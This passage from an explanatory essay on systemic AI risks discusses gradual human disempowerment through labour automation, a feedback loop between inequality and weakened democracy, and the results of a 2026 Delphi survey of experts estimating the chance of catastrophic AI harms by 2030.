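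If AI takes over most labour and thinking, refusing to take part has less effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on natural resource income and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from workers. If a quarter of them strike, it loses $20. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and workers only $8, the same strike costs the government $2, so it can afford to ignore the strikers even though they still have the right to strike.

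Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in another. Companies that need few workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that make it easier to replace the rest. AI-generated media could make the change seem natural or desirable. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might at first grow richer while losing influence relative to AI. In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe, people would eventually be unable to secure even what they need to live and would have no way to reverse the process.

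Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction or collapse, since people could live comfortably after losing all say over the future. They add that it requires people both to hand decisions to AI and to lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. A city that lets AI set its bus timetable, for example, hasn't lost control if the council can hire planners again next year.

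Gradual disempowerment needs neither an attacker nor a power-seeking AI, so in that respect it is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about capitalism than Kasirzadeh's scenario is. The main disagreement is that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will replace people in almost every role, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated tasks to become cheap and people to move to other work, much of it controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if AI could one day do every task people do now, "this does not mean that human labor will be superfluous".

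Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion requires people to remain better than AI, or at least cheaper, at some of the new tasks. The Danish survey found that some chatbot users had taken on new work such as checking AI's output, which supports their conclusion for now. The survey can't show whether more capable AI will do the checking too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view fails if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. In that case, the inequality and concentrated power on their list could lead to the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

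People could also lose much of their influence without becoming unnecessary. If AI did half of a country's work, a general strike would still stop the other half. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systemic risks are extremely serious but not existential best fits such a future.

### How inequality and weak democracy feed each other

An otherwise manageable harm can become much worse if it weakens the institutions that would correct it. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop of this kind between inequality and democracy. If AI reduces the value of many people's work, income becomes more concentrated. The rich then gain more influence over politics, while corruption, populism and public discontent grow. A weakened democracy is less able to pass policies that reduce inequality, so inequality grows further.

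Bell and Korinek refer to "multiplier effects", which a simple formula can illustrate:

total increase = first increase / (1 − f)

Here f is the fraction of each increase in inequality that comes back through politics as a further increase. If AI widens the income gap between two groups by $1,000 a year and f is 0.3, weaker policies add $300, which leads to another $90, and so on, for a total of about $1,430. If f is 0.5, the total is $2,000. If f is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

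Economists don't have a reliable value for f, and it could change suddenly. Bell and Korinek (2024) warn in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, that the loop could speed up after a shock such as large-scale job losses. Society might then settle into a state with much greater income inequality and less political influence for ordinary citizens. This would be hard to reverse even if AI stopped improving.

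The fraction f could also be negative. If inequality leads people to vote for higher taxes, those taxes shrink the original increase. With an f of −0.3, the $1,000 gap falls to about $770. The rise of socialism during the Industrial Revolution was one such reaction to inequality.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this kind of resistance is missing from the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He says they model only the feedback that makes things worse and show society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and includes citizens who resist surveillance, although in her example their resistance provokes more surveillance. But Jedlička is right that people often change course when they dislike where a technology is taking them. The crowd that defied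 Hungary's ban on Pride and the American voters who defeated many AI-backed candidates are recent examples.

Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption could come from people reacting to what they expect AI to do before it does it, much as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Conflict over AI can therefore interrupt a gradual slide into disempowerment and still do a lot of harm.

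Other pairs of harms could reinforce each other in similar ways. Voters who no longer trust recordings are less likely to punish a corrupt minister, and a government that escapes punishment can put more pressure on the press. A supplier whose model every bank uses gains market power, which helps it keep rivals out. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are, so they justify watching the harms together but don't yet support a forecast of collapse.

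Bell and Korinek recommend acting on both sides of their loop. To reduce inequality, they would strengthen unions, enforce antitrust law, steer AI research towards tools that help workers, and stop taxing employers more heavily for hiring people than for buying machines. To strengthen democracy, they suggest public funding of election campaigns and letting citizens allocate part of public budgets. Because of the loop, an improvement on either side should also help the other. If AI eventually leaves many people without work, they think governments may need to distribute income in a way that doesn't depend on jobs.

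### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The most detailed attempt to quantify these harms is the expert survey cited earlier for its ranking of power centralization. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the full results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

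Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they rated. The levels covered ten kinds of damage, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
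| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

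Experts did this twice, once assuming no extra precautions against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The next table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity and two others relevant to the comparison.

| Risk | No extra precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
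| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to release AI) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% |

Power centralization and inequality were among only five risks that stayed above 10 percent with precautions. One expert said the organizations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards can do little to change. Another said AI can enrich its owners while automation removes other people's jobs. These answers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that some systemic risks are extremely serious and need remedies outside the laboratory.

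Experts did not rate systemic risks above catastrophic ones. They rated power centralization about as likely to cause catastrophic harm as misalignment, and somewhat less likely than weapons and cyberattacks. These differences are uncertain. With its margin of error, the estimate for power centralization ranges from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, and the average severity scores of the top five risks all fall between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5.

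The word "catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. The financial threshold, a loss of $100 billion, is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. The $200 billion fall in consumer spending that Bivens calculated for a drop in share prices would pass that threshold, though few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because existing damage from some risks already exceeded that amount. A loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

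In forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The participants also differed. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some had also volunteered, and people who are worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer.

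The categories match the four harms only loosely. "False information" means errors that AI produces or spreads inadvertently, so it leaves out most deepfakes and the liar's dividend. "Loss of consensus reality", a separate item about people losing a shared picture of the world, is closer to the harm of eroded trust, but it wasn't among the top five for severity. "Power centralization" includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits, so it overlaps with inequality. Monoculture had no item of its own.

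Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6 percent each). Systemic risks rank higher by this measure, but the experts were still divided, and fewer than a third chose any one risk.

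Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason not to rely on these results, since they reject probability estimates for AI takeover as ungrounded. Saeri and colleagues concede that their own estimates for misalignment and power centralization are especially hard to check because of the lack of historical cases. If such estimates are too poorly grounded to justify restricting AI, they are also too poorly grounded to show that power centralization, at 18 percent, is a greater danger than misalignment, at 17 percent.
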